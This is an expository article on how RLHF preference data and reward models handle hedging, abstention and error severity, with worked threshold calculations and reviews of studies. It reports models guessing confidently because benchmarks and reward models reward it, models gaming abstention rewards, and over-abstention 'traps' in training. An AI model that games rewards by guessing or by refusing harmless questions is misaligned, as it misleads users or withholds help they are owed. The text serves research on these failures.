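Raters also appear to dislike hedged answers, which commit to a claim but admit that it may be wrong. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found expressions of doubt in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones across four preference datasets. Expressions of certainty, such as "I'm 100% certain", were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% compared with 2.72%. This suggests that raters penalise doubt but don't reward expressions of certainty.

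An answer can sound confident without claiming certainty. When Zhou and colleagues asked 25 people whether they would rely on an AI's answer to a trivia question, the participants accepted plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as statements that claimed certainty. They chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time when the AI expressed doubt.

The differences in the preference data are small, and hedged answers may have been worse for other reasons. For example, a model might express doubt more often when it doesn't know the answer. One of the four datasets was synthetic, so not every label came from a human rater.

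Fein and colleagues isolated the effect of hedging by comparing identical answers with and without the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". All five reward models preferred a wrong answer without the hedge to the same answer with it. Adding the hedge to the correct answer reduced their accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6%. Such a reward model would probably prefer "The limit is 4,000 milligrams" to "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the limit is 4,000 milligrams", although the second would encourage the user to check. The tests don't show whether this bias came from human labels, AI labels or the training method.

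People who know a subject may react differently to hedging. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten experts tested a system that answers questions about research papers, and most preferred that it admit its limits rather than give an unreliable answer.

### Expert and lay raters

Experts don't always check carefully. Only one of those ten set out to check the system's citations, and the others found incorrect ones by chance.

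Lay people often accept answers that experts doubt. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed about 100 people answers to medical questions, some written by doctors and some by GPT-3, a model from 2020. Participants called 95% of the accurate AI answers valid, compared with 87% of the less accurate ones and 81% of the doctors' answers. They were about equally willing to follow all three. But the less accurate group included answers that doctors had mostly rated "maybe" accurate, so not all of them were false.

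The gap between experts and lay people persists with newer models. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-5.6's replies to people who described personal problems on Reddit. Some replies endorsed the poster's view of events, for example by agreeing that someone else was to blame. This could reinforce a one-sided view and make a conflict worse, though it isn't always a mistake.

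Raters first marked whether a reply endorsed the writer's view and then scored how strongly, which separates failing to notice a problem from disagreeing about its severity. Most lay raters noticed endorsement in only 60% of the cases that both clinically trained raters had identified. They also found friend-style replies about as helpful as therapist-style replies, although the friend-style replies endorsed the writer's view more often. Two AI judges agreed substantially with the clinically trained raters.

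*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) similarly reports that crowd raters agreed poorly with experts on how empathetic messages were (median kappa 0.33) and gave higher scores.

Raters also mark errors that aren't there. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) reviewed 108 error marks that crowd raters had made in texts and judged only 45.3% of them correct, even though the raters had passed a qualification task. If Hosking and colleagues' raters were wrong as often, they found even fewer real errors than the percentages suggest.

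### Giving raters help from AI

An AI fact-checker can find errors that a rater would miss, but it can also lead the rater to accept its mistakes. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested both effects at Google DeepMind, using 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers that careful raters had already classified as accurate or inaccurate.

Crowd raters who could search the web classified 75.1% of the sentences correctly. Taking the majority vote for each sentence raised this to 80.6%, while an AI fact-checker reached 87.7%. The fact-checker judged each sentence up to 50 times, and the researchers measured its confidence by how consistent its verdicts were. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the raters' majority vote. Using the raters' majority vote for just these sentences raised overall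 accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then showed raters different parts of the fact-checker's work on the difficult sentences. Search results with relevant quotations raised individual raters' accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. These results helped when the fact-checker's verdict was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Raters who also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict did better when the verdict was right, reaching up to 86% accuracy, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong, so their overall accuracy did not clearly improve.

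Combining the fact-checker with majority votes from raters who saw only the evidence gave the best result, 91.3%. But every false sentence counts equally in this figure, so missing a film's wrong release date lowers it as much as missing a dangerous dose.

In a later round, when raters had more experience, showing them evidence no longer helped them classify the difficult sentences. Unaided raters classified 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, and showing raters the fact-checker's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate.

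Earlier work with AI critics had a related limit. Jain and colleagues report that OpenAI's CriticGPT, which writes critiques of other models' answers, did better than individual people in 2024, but that people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, warns that raters who receive a persuasive explanation may always defer to the AI and so add nothing.

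*JuICE* (2026) used two native speakers and two AI judges to look for cultural and linguistic errors in chat models' answers. Anything an AI judge flagged entered the dataset only if both native speakers agreed it was an error. This filters out the AI judges' false alarms, but it also removes any real error they flagged that either speaker failed to recognise.

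## Why a ranking does not say how bad a wrong answer is

Even if raters caught every error, they would only rank wrong answers below right ones. Those rankings can teach a chat model which of two answers is better, but not what to do when it is uncertain whether its answer is right.

When a model is uncertain, it can answer plainly, hedge or abstain. It might give its answer a 70% chance of being right both for a film's release year and for the safe dose of a drug. Most people would want it to guess the year but not the dose, because a wrong dose could do them far more harm. A preference label doesn't record how harmful a wrong answer could be.

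### When guessing pays

Leave hedging aside for now. Let a right answer be worth 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −c, so that c measures the harm of a mistake against the benefit of a right answer. If the model has a chance p of being right, answering is worth on average

p − (1 − p)c.

Abstaining is worth 0, so answering pays only when

p > c/(1 + c).

| Cost of a wrong answer (c) | Answer only if the chance of being right is above |
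|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 20% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 99 | 99% |

The problem is older than chat models. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026), a paper on training with error penalties, cites C. K. Chow's 1970 paper on the trade-off between errors and rejections in recognition systems.

If a rater puts the right answer first, the abstention second and the wrong answer last, that ranking fits every row of the table except the top one. The same rater might think a penalty of 0.25 for a wrong answer is reasonable in a pub quiz but want a penalty of 99 when the question is about a drug dose. The ranking would be identical in both cases, so it is compatible with any threshold between 0% and 100%.

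### What Bradley–Terry scores imply

A reward model gives answers numerical scores, so in practice it does set a threshold. Under the Bradley–Terry model, those scores come from how often raters choose one answer over another. Call the gap between a right answer and an abstention G₁, and the gap between an abstention and a wrong answer G₂. The implied cost c is G₂/G₁, and guessing pays when

p > G₂/(G₁ + G₂).

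Suppose raters prefer right answers to abstentions 90% of the time, but prefer abstentions to wrong answers only 60% of the time because they miss many of the errors. Then G₁ = ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20, and G₂ = ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. The threshold is 0.41/2.60, or about 16%. A model that maximises its score should therefore guess even when its answer has a five-in-six chance of being wrong.

The threshold rises as raters choose abstentions over wrong answers more reliably:

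| Raters prefer the abstention to the wrong answer | G₂ | Implied cost (c) | Guessing pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.18 | 16% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1 | 50% |
| 98% | 3.89 | 1.77 | 64% |

If the figure is below 50%, wrong answers score higher than abstentions, so guessing is always the better strategy. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) formally models a similar danger, in which a reward model can score a fluent but false answer higher than a true one that is less polished or admits uncertainty.

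These percentages are invented, but there are good reasons to expect the second to be lower than the first. In a guest lecture at Stanford, *Towards More Truthful LLMs*, Mitchell (2023) argued that human labels "only weakly encourage truth" because people find it much harder to decide whether an answer is accurate than whether they like it.

The calculation also assumes that the chat model knows its own chance of being right and maximizes only its average score. In practice, the KL penalty turns the sharp threshold into a gradual shift. For example, a model that is 30% likely to be right might initially guess and abstain equally often. With the 16% threshold and β = 0.1, the ideal trained model would guess about 43 times for each abstention.

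The reward model must also be able to tell right answers from wrong ones. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) found that a reward model's mistakes could seriously undermine training for factual accuracy, and proposed more conservative reward models for long answers. Much of the later work on abstention avoids the problem by checking short answers against known correct ones.

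The Bradley–Terry formula must fit all three kinds of comparison at once. Gaps of 2.20 and 0.41 imply that raters will choose a right answer over a wrong one 93% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because raters who miss the error have little reason to prefer either answer. If that figure were 78%, and the data contained equal numbers of each comparison, the best-fitting gaps would be about 1.60 and 0.13, and the threshold would fall to about 7%.

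RLHF with a low threshold need not make a model invent more than it did before. Even a small penalty discourages the wildest guesses, and a reward for right answers encourages the model to use what it has learned. Diogo Almeida, one of InstructGPT's authors, argued in a talk that an unsure model can favour the response most likely to please the user. AI Engineer (2026), a write-up of the talk, also notes that InstructGPT made things up less often than the GPT-3 model it started from.

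### Reliable choices and serious errors

The gap between two answers' scores measures how reliably raters choose one over the other, not how much harm the worse one would do. EPFL's lecture on choice models, *ee 628 Lecture 05 Alignment* (2025), states the underlying assumption that the value a person gets from choosing A over B is a function of how often they choose A in repeated trials.

Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, says that a preference model calculates "how big of a difference there is between the two outputs". This is reasonable if "difference" means a difference in scores, but readers could easily take it to mean a difference in quality or harm. Nearly everyone would choose £11 over £10, and nearly everyone would choose £1,000 over £10. People make the two choices about equally reliably, although they gain £1 from the first and £990 from the second.

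Raters' choices can even lead to a larger penalty for a minor error than for a serious one. Suppose 98% of raters prefer an abstention to the wrong year for a famous film, because they remember the year, while 60% prefer an abstention to a wrong drug dose. If right answers beat abstentions 90% of the time on both subjects, the model should be 64% sure before giving the year but only 16% sure before giving the dose.

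How often people choose an answer partly reflects how much better they think it is. When two answers are close, people tend to waver, and in the repeated comparisons described earlier they often changed their minds about answers they had called only slightly better. But once nearly everyone notices an error and rejects the answer, a more serious error can't make them reject it much more often.

To produce a threshold of 75% in the example above, raters would have to prefer the abstention 729 times out of 730. A threshold of 90% would require odds of about 387 million to 1. If raters click the wrong button just 1% of the time, the threshold can't exceed 68%.

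The confidence threshold for guessing can be higher if raters care less about right answers. If they prefer right answers to abstentions only 60% of the time, and abstentions to wrong answers 98% of the time, guessing has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model is more than 91% likely to be right. But this higher threshold comes from the raters' weak preference for right answers, so the model would also abstain on harmless questions where most users would welcome a guess.

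### When to hedge

A hedged answer lies between answering plainly and abstaining. If it is right, it is usually worth less than a plain answer because the user may still have to check it. If it is wrong, it should do less harm for the same reason. Let a right hedged answer be worth h and a wrong one −k, with h between 0 and 1 and k between 0 and c. Then

- hedging beats abstaining when p > k/(h + k), and
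- answering plainly beats hedging when p > (c − k)/(c − k + 1 − h).

If c = 3, h = 0.6 and k = 0.6, the model should abstain when its answer is less than 50% likely to be right, hedge between 50% and 86%, and answer plainly above that. If users ignored the warning when the answer was wrong and distrusted the answer when it was right, the values might instead be h = 0.2 and k = 2.5, with c still 3. Hedging would then never be the best choice, and the model should switch from abstaining to answering plainly at 75%.

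Both sets of values put the five outcomes in the same order, from best to worst: right and plain, right and hedged, abstention, wrong and hedged, wrong and plain. A rater could rank all five correctly without showing whether the model should ever hedge.

How much harm a hedge prevents depends on whether it appears on an answer that is wrong. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) tested this in a joint task where people could accept or reject an AI system's contributions. When the researchers added hedges to all the wrong turns and no others, people accepted 34% of the wrong turns, compared with 59% without hedges. Acceptance of correct turns didn't change significantly. If a mistake does harm only when someone accepts it, these hedges prevented about two-fifths of the harm.

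The system's own hedges were less useful. It placed 29 hedges on wrong turns and 13 on correct ones, but they had no significant effect on how often people accepted either kind of turn.

Language models also tend to hedge in the wrong places when not asked to hedge. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers carried no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, so hedging was somewhat informative, but not enough for a user to rely on an answer just because it sounded sure. If a correct answer scores 1, an error −3 and an abstention 0, the average unhedged answer in this test would score about −0.6, so abstaining on all of them would have been better.

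### Schulman's talk on truthfulness

In April 2023, John Schulman gave a talk at the University of California, Berkeley, on how reinforcement learning could make language models more truthful. One chapter of the recording by the university's electrical engineering and computer science department is called "When should you hedge".

According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Schulman began with a weakness of supervised fine-tuning. If the training data pair the question "What was the name of the spin-off movie about Han Solo?" with the answer "Solo", a model that already has this information learns to answer from information it has, but a model without it learns to answer confidently anyway. The people who write the examples usually can't tell which of these the model will learn.

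A model can learn from example answers how to express doubt or question a false premise, but it can't easily learn from them when to do so, since that depends on what it knows. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, so the model can gradually learn when these responses are appropriate.

However, where that boundary falls depends on the scores. Schulman pointed out that OpenAI's reward model learned from rankings and so didn't give an effective signal of how much better, more informative or more correct an answer was. Long answers made the problem harder, because an answer might contain a single error in 100 lines of code. Raters also sometimes lacked the information to check a statement.

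Schulman (2023), in *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback*, described RLHF as a series of stand-ins for what developers want, and warned that every step can take the trained model further from it. Turning rankings into scores is one step where this can happen.

Goldberg (2023) retold Schulman's argument in a post and added a practical difficulty. Reinforcement learning can't reward "I don't know" if the model never says it, so developers may first need to train the model on supervised examples of abstention, which risks teaching it to abstain too often. Goldberg suggested giving very high scores to right answers, medium-low scores to abstentions and strongly negative scores to wrong answers, but warned that this "is not easy to get right".

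If a right answer scores 10, an abstention 2 and a wrong answer −10, guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining when the chance of being right is above 60%. If a wrong answer scores −100 instead, that chance must be above about 93%. Both sets of scores rank the three responses in the same order, and both fit Goldberg's description.

### Kalai and colleagues' proposal

By 2025, attention had shifted to the tests developers use to compare models. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that most of these tests reward guessing. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI.

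Kalai and colleagues first explain why a model makes things up after pretraining, even if every document it learned from was correct. To generate only valid statements, a model must in effect be able to tell valid statements from invalid ones. They prove that its rate of false statements is at least about twice its error rate at telling the two apart, minus correction terms that are often small.

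Birthdays are a good example because no pattern connects a person's name to a date. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's own birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Kalai and colleagues point out that a finished chat model need not make such errors, since a system could look up a fixed set of answers and otherwise say "I don't know". They argue that post-training doesn't produce this behaviour because most benchmarks award 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so c = 0. A guess with any chance of being right then has a higher expected score than saying "I don't know".

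Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 questions out of 100. Model A abstains on the other 30, while Model B guesses and gets 3 right and 27 wrong. If each correct answer earns 1 point and errors carry no penalty, Model B wins by 73 points to 70. With a penalty of 1 point per error, Model A would win by 70 to 46.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to score answers from 1 to 10, but its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing made-up information.

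They propose telling the model the penalty in advance. The instructions would tell it to answer only if it is more than t confident, and would state that a right answer scores 1 point, "I don't know" scores 0 and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. This penalty comes from solving the earlier threshold formula for c. It is 1 for a threshold of 50% and 9 for 90%. For 75%, the paper lists a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of 67%.

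India's JEE and older versions of the American SAT state a penalty for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want established benchmarks to do the same, including SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix software. They think adding a few specialised tests for invented answers would have little effect while the main tests still rewarded guessing.

Stating the threshold also lets one model do well at every level of caution. It could guess when t is 10% and abstain on the same question when t is 90%. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. If the penalty is hidden, a model can't adjust its caution to match, and developers have to agree on a single trade-off between answering more questions and making fewer mistakes.

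### Objections to stated penalties

A test can include the penalty for an error in the model's instructions, but someone has to choose the number. Kalai and colleagues say the ideal penalty might reflect likely real-world harm, but they consider this impractical because harm varies with the question, the application and the users. They therefore accept thresholds that are somewhat arbitrary or even random. In a short talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, co-author Santosh Vempala said a wrong answer could count "as negative as you want".

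That is a reasonable way to test whether a model can follow a threshold. It doesn't establish which threshold the model should use when someone asks about a drug dose, since few users attach a penalty to their questions. A developer could set a higher threshold for medical questions, but would first have to judge the likely harm of a wrong answer.

The proposal also gives every wrong answer to a question the same penalty, whether a birthday is off by a day or by six months. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" is a "false trichotomy", but argue that it is still better than sorting them only into right and wrong. They also say that the scheme doesn't yet cover responses that hedge, leave out doubtful details or ask a question, and that a long answer with one mistake should be scored differently from one with many.

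An answer to an ambiguous prompt may be correct for the words but wrong for the user, such as an answer about mobile phones when someone asks about phones and means landlines. In *Wrong with Confidence*, only 27 of 471 answers to underspecified prompts (5.7%) stated which person or thing the model had assumed the user meant, or noted that something was missing. A penalty for wrong answers would encourage models to abstain in these cases, but a clarifying question might be more useful.

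Another difficulty is that a model needs an accurate estimate of how likely it is to be right. Kalai and colleagues reproduce results for GPT-4 in which the pretrained model's confidence closely matched its accuracy on multiple-choice questions, but matched it less well after reinforcement learning. Mitchell also reported that models trained with RLHF were worse calibrated by default, although asking them to state their confidence in words helped. If a model is right only half the time when its confidence is 90%, it will still guess in those cases under a rule that it should answer only when it is more than 75% confident.

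Kalai and colleagues show that benchmarks reward guessing, but they don't measure how much developers train towards benchmark scores. New benchmarks also wouldn't change what raters prefer. If raters still miss 40% of wrong answers, a reward model trained on their choices will still give abstention too little reward, even if the finished model is tested with a penalty of 9 for wrong answers.

The size of the penalty also matters. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) compares scoring schemes for multiple-choice questions, including one that deducts 1/(N − 1) points for a wrong answer when there are N options. With four options, the penalty is one-third of a point, so answering raises the expected score only if the model has more than a 25% chance of being right. A blind guess has exactly a 25% chance, so it gains nothing on average, but guessing still raises the expected score once the model can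 rule out one option.

### Training models with penalties

Several research groups have built such rewards into training, mostly on questions with known answers. *TruthRL* (2025) gives a right answer 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. The training algorithm generates several answers to a question and compares each reward with the group's average. When wrong answers and abstentions both received −1, training did not favour abstaining over answering wrongly, and abstentions soon fell to nearly zero. With three different rewards, the model continued to abstain.

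The choice of reward determines how cautious the model becomes. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for abstaining and found that the reward directly controlled the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers. Moderate rewards worked best, particularly for larger models.

Training can also make a model abstain too much. *KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention trap" that appears early in training. If a group contains wrong answers and abstentions but no right answers, abstaining earns the highest reward, and the model may learn to abstain before it has found out which questions it can answer. Once every response in a group is an abstention, all the rewards are equal and the algorithm has nothing to learn from. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* describes the same loss of signal and adds that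 the KL penalty can also stop working as an anchor.

It isn't always clear when a model abstains too much. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) gives hand-picked examples from a small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, that answered when it was moderately confident but withheld an educated guess on other questions. The paper treats this as a way of gaming the reward. That would be true for a pub quiz, but most users asking about a drug dose would want the model to withhold a guess that is probably wrong.

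*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a single model to answer only when its confidence reaches whatever threshold the user sets, as Kalai and colleagues proposed. It reports that smaller models can learn to recognise their own limits better than larger ones, which suggests that training can at least partly correct poor calibration after RLHF.

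A model trained with one fixed penalty learns only one threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that TruthRL uses a single penalty of 1, while another method, Reinforced Hesitation, trains a separate model for each penalty. The paper proposes RLEC and reports competitive calibration with little loss of general ability. The developer or user still has to choose the threshold, as with the other methods.

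## Ways to record and weight severity

Besides asking raters which answer is better, developers can ask how much better it is, or have raters mark each mistake and rate how serious it is. Asking about preference strength takes seconds and fits easily into ordinary RLHF, but it combines all the differences between the two answers into one rating. Marking mistakes takes more care, but it can record a dangerous dose separately from an ugly layout.

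### Preference strength in the loss

For Llama 2, Meta's open chat model from 2023, raters called the chosen answer significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (which also covered cases where they were unsure). *Llama 2* (2023) converts this grade into a margin m and subtracts it from the gap in scores. If Δr is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's, then

margin loss = −log σ(Δr − m).

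According to *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), Meta tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for the four grades. With a margin of 3, the gap between the two responses' scores must reach 3 before the loss falls to 0.69, which is the plain Bradley–Terry loss at a gap of 0.

NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference dataset has three grades, "slightly better", "better" and "much better", worth 1, 2 and 3. For this dataset, Wang and colleagues proposed a scaled loss that uses the grade as a multiplier:

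scaled loss = −m log σ(Δr).

A pair marked "much better" then counts as much as three copies of a pair marked "slightly better". The table shows all three losses for a pair marked "much better" (m = 3).

| Gap in scores (Δr) | Plain loss | Margin loss | Scaled loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| −1 | 1.31 | 4.02 | 3.94 |
| −3 | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 |

The margin loss penalises the reward model when it scores the preferred response higher, but by too little for the grade. The scaled loss penalises small gaps fairly lightly and gives its largest penalties to pairs that the reward model ranks in the wrong order.

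Wang and colleagues suggest that the margin loss of 2.13 at a gap of 1 could push a reward model away from a correct prediction. This pair alone can't do that, because its loss keeps falling as the gap widens. Training also depends on the slope of the loss, not its height, and at a gap of 1 the slopes are similar (0.88 for the margin loss and 0.81 for the scaled loss). They differ more at a gap of 3, where the margin loss has a slope of 0.50 and the scaled loss 0.14, and at −3, where the slopes are 1.00 and 2.86. The margin loss therefore puts more weight on widening the gap in pairs that are already in the right order, which may hinder learning from other pairs, while the scaled loss puts more weight on correcting bad reversals.

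### Which loss did better

Meta found that the margin improved its helpfulness reward model, especially on pairs whose answers clearly differed. The finished reward model picked the raters' choice in 80.7% of pairs marked "significantly better" but only 54.7% of those marked "negligibly better". Meta considered accuracy on the clearer pairs more important for improving the chat model.

A year later, Meta removed the margin because, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the improvements diminished as the amount of data grew. This may be because a larger dataset contains more similar pairs, so a reward model can learn which differences matter from how consistently raters choose. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that using preference strength "has not converged as a standard practice".

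Wang and colleagues compared the losses on RewardBench, a test of how often a reward model picks the better of two answers. The plain and margin losses both scored 91.5, and the scaled loss scored 92.7. When the researchers started from a model already trained to predict helpfulness scores, the plain, margin and scaled losses scored 92.7, 93.0 and 93.7.

The advantage was harder to see in chat models. The researchers also trained three chat models, one each with the DPO version of the plain, margin and scaled losses. On Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the models scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 respectively, each with an uncertainty of about 3 points.

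The scaled loss does not always produce a better reward model than the margin loss. Afsharrad and colleagues trained three small models on each of two NVIDIA datasets. The scaled loss did better in five of six comparisons on the RewardBench test, but worse in four of six on RM-Bench.

### When a minority feels strongly

Suppose ten raters compare the two headache answers from earlier. Six find the detailed timetable slightly better, and four notice its dangerous paracetamol limit and find the cautious answer much better. If each vote is entered separately, the plain loss puts the timetable ahead by 0.41. Under the scaled loss, the timetable has 6 × 1 = 6 units of support and the cautious answer has 4 × 3 = 12, so the cautious answer leads by ln 2, or 0.69.

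That would be a good outcome here, but the calculation would be the same if the four raters simply hated timetables, which is the danger Siththaranjan and colleagues warned of.

Combining the votes first can erase a strong minority view. For HelpSteer2-Preference, NVIDIA kept the three most similar grades for each pair, averaged them and rounded the result. If three of five raters find the timetable slightly better, and two notice the dose and find the cautious answer much better, this method drops the two raters' grades and labels the timetable slightly better.

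With this filtering, the researchers' reward model scored 93.7 on RewardBench. It scored 92.3 when they kept all the grades and the pairs on which grades varied widely. Most outlying grades may well be mistakes, but a serious error that few raters notice also produces outlying grades. Discarding those grades would hardly change the score on a benchmark that measures average accuracy.

### Strong preferences for minor reasons

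A strong preference does not necessarily mean that the rejected answer contains a serious error. Under the HelpSteer2-Preference guidelines, raters were to choose "much better" if only one answer was correct, if only one followed all the instructions, or if there were "major differences in readability and formatting". On the ibuprofen question, raters following these rules could give three very different faults the same grade.

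| Fault in the rejected answer | Grade | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, but one unbroken block of text | Much better (3) | None |
| 1959 instead of 1969 | Much better (3) | Almost none |
| 4,000 milligrams instead of 1,200 | Much better (3) | Serious |

One of NVIDIA's examples mixes such faults. The prompt asks for a list of ways to increase oxygen emissions, with the items labelled in lower-case letters. The rejected answer uses capitals and also recommends exercise, on the false premise that respiration releases oxygen. The explanation for the "much better" grade lists the capitals first and the false science second, and the single score of 3 covers both faults.

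When both answers contained egregious errors, raters could mark that neither was valid, and NVIDIA excluded those votes. This spares raters a meaningless choice, but the reward model may learn nothing from a pair in which both answers recommend a dangerous drug dose.

Developers could make preference strength a better measure of severity, for example by asking raters to reserve the top grade for answers that might hurt someone. In the earlier calculation, raters preferred an abstention to a wrong answer 60% of the time, which led to a guessing threshold of 16%. Suppose the 60% grade their preference 3 because they see the danger, while the other 40% grade theirs 1. With the scaled loss, the split has the same effect as one of 82% to 18%, and the threshold rises to about 41% if the comparisons between right answers and abstentions stay the same.

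To handle the worst answers separately, Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. Only the safety score counted when a prompt was tagged as likely to provoke unsafe answers or when the safety score was below 0.15, so usefulness could not offset danger. At that cutoff, 89% of the responses the safety model flagged were unsafe, but it caught only 55% of all unsafe responses.

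### Learning the grades from the data

The Bradley–Terry model gives no basis for weighting "much better" three times as heavily as "slightly better". Afsharrad and colleagues object that margins and multipliers are not based on any model of how people assign grades. Developers set the numbers by hand and have to readjust them whenever the scale changes.

Their alternative is ordinal regression, an established statistical method for ordered categories such as "mild", "moderate" and "severe". It treats the grades as regions on a line, and training learns the boundaries between them together with the reward model's scores. With boundaries t₁, t₂ and t₃, the probability that a rater calls answer A "slightly better" is

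σ(t₂ − Δr) − σ(t₁ − Δr),

where Δr is now A's score minus B's. The other grades work the same way. A tie lies between −t₁ and t₁, and "much better" covers everything beyond t₃. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual grade.

Suppose the boundaries are 0.5, 1.5 and 3. If A leads by 2 points, the model predicts that 27% of raters will rate A much better, 35% better and 20% slightly better, while the other 18% will rate them tied or prefer B.

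This loss can penalise a gap for being too large. If a rater calls A slightly better, the loss is 1.41 for a gap of 1 and 4.97 for a gap of 6. The plain loss would fall from 0.31 to almost zero over the same range. A slight preference therefore counts as evidence that the two answers deserve similar scores.

The boundaries still don't measure harm. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that once the model places every training pair in the right region, multiplying all the scores and boundaries by the same number above 1 lowers the loss. They add a penalty on large boundaries to keep them from growing without limit.

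In the main version, the boundaries are the same whichever answer wins. This version had the best average in 7 of 12 comparisons across RewardBench and RM-Bench, so it outperforms the simpler losses in some settings but not in general. It also predicted the grades themselves better than a margin-trained model with boundaries added afterwards. On 448 test pairs, it predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time, compared with 16.1% and 48.7% for the margin-trained model.

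The researchers also report an 87% reduction in "error severity", their term for the size of the score gap when the reward model prefers the wrong answer. The gap averaged 3.83 for a plain Bradley–Terry model and 0.50 for theirs. Smaller gaps should make the chat model less likely to learn a bad preference. But the measure does not measure how much an answer could hurt a user, and some of the reduction may come from the penalty on large boundaries, which also discourages large scores.

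Learned boundaries seem well suited to raters who use the same scale differently. Performance hardly changed when the researchers shifted grades by one level, even when they shifted every label. Learned boundaries could therefore help with differences like those between NVIDIA's two vendors, whose raters tended to express preferences of different strengths. The result also suggests that these benchmarks don't depend much on the exact grade.

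*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses ordered categories for single answers instead, and can train on labels of "good", "normal" and "bad".

### Margins without numerical grades

Some methods set a different margin for each pair without asking anyone for a number. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, have an annotator look at two preferences and say which is stronger. If the preference for A over B is stronger than the preference for C over D, the gap between C and D becomes the margin for A and B:

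loss = −log σ(Δr for A and B − Δr for C and D).

Training holds the second gap fixed while it adjusts the first. Otherwise the model could lower the loss by reversing its preference between C and D.

The researchers built this into DPO and tested it on Llama 3.2 3B. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 compared randomly paired preferences from a set of 5,000. A separate reward model scored the resulting chat model's answers higher than those of ordinary DPO 62.2% of the time. The figure was 56.9% with margins taken from numerical scores and 50.7% with the scaled loss.

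Another version compared each preference with two weaker ones. It chose the preferred answer in 80% of test pairs, about 8 percentage points more than the other methods. But its accuracy didn't fall when the researchers replaced the strength comparisons with random labels, so the improvement probably came from which pairs appeared most often in training.

GPT-4.1 agreed with the order implied by the dataset's scores 75.4% of the time. Those scores also came from language models, and no human raters took part. The format would still suit human raters, and a developer could change the question from "Which preference is stronger?" to "Which mistake could do more harm?"

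*ChARM* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) does not need raters to judge how strongly they prefer an answer. Its reward model, which scores role-playing conversations, can still generate text, and the margin depends on how much more likely the model is to generate the chosen answer than the rejected one. The paper reports a 13% improvement over the Bradley–Terry model in ranking preferences.

The margin a model assigns between two answers is a poor guide to factual severity. Two answers that differ only in giving 1,200 or 4,000 milligrams read equally naturally, so a model that hasn't learned the limit would assign them a margin close to zero.

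### Error weights from machine translation

Evaluators of machine translation can record severity more directly. Under the Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) framework, an annotator marks the words that are wrong, names the type of error and rates its severity. *Guiding Large Language Models to Post-Edit Machine Translation with Error Annotations* (Ki and Carpuat, 2024) includes the example "The newer items are bagged only". The German translation says that new items come only with luggage, and the annotation marks the words about luggage as a major mistranslation.

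In a widely used version from 2021, Freitag and colleagues at Google gave a minor error 1 penalty point, a major error 5, and a "non-translation" 25. The last category is for output too garbled or unrelated to the source for anyone to mark individual errors. The total is

penalty = (1 × minor errors) + (5 × major errors) + (25 × non-translations).

A translation with one major error therefore scores worse than one with four minor errors, by 5 points to 4. A fifth minor error would make the two scores equal. If a major error counted for only 3 points, the translation with four minor errors would score worse, even though the annotators had marked the same errors.

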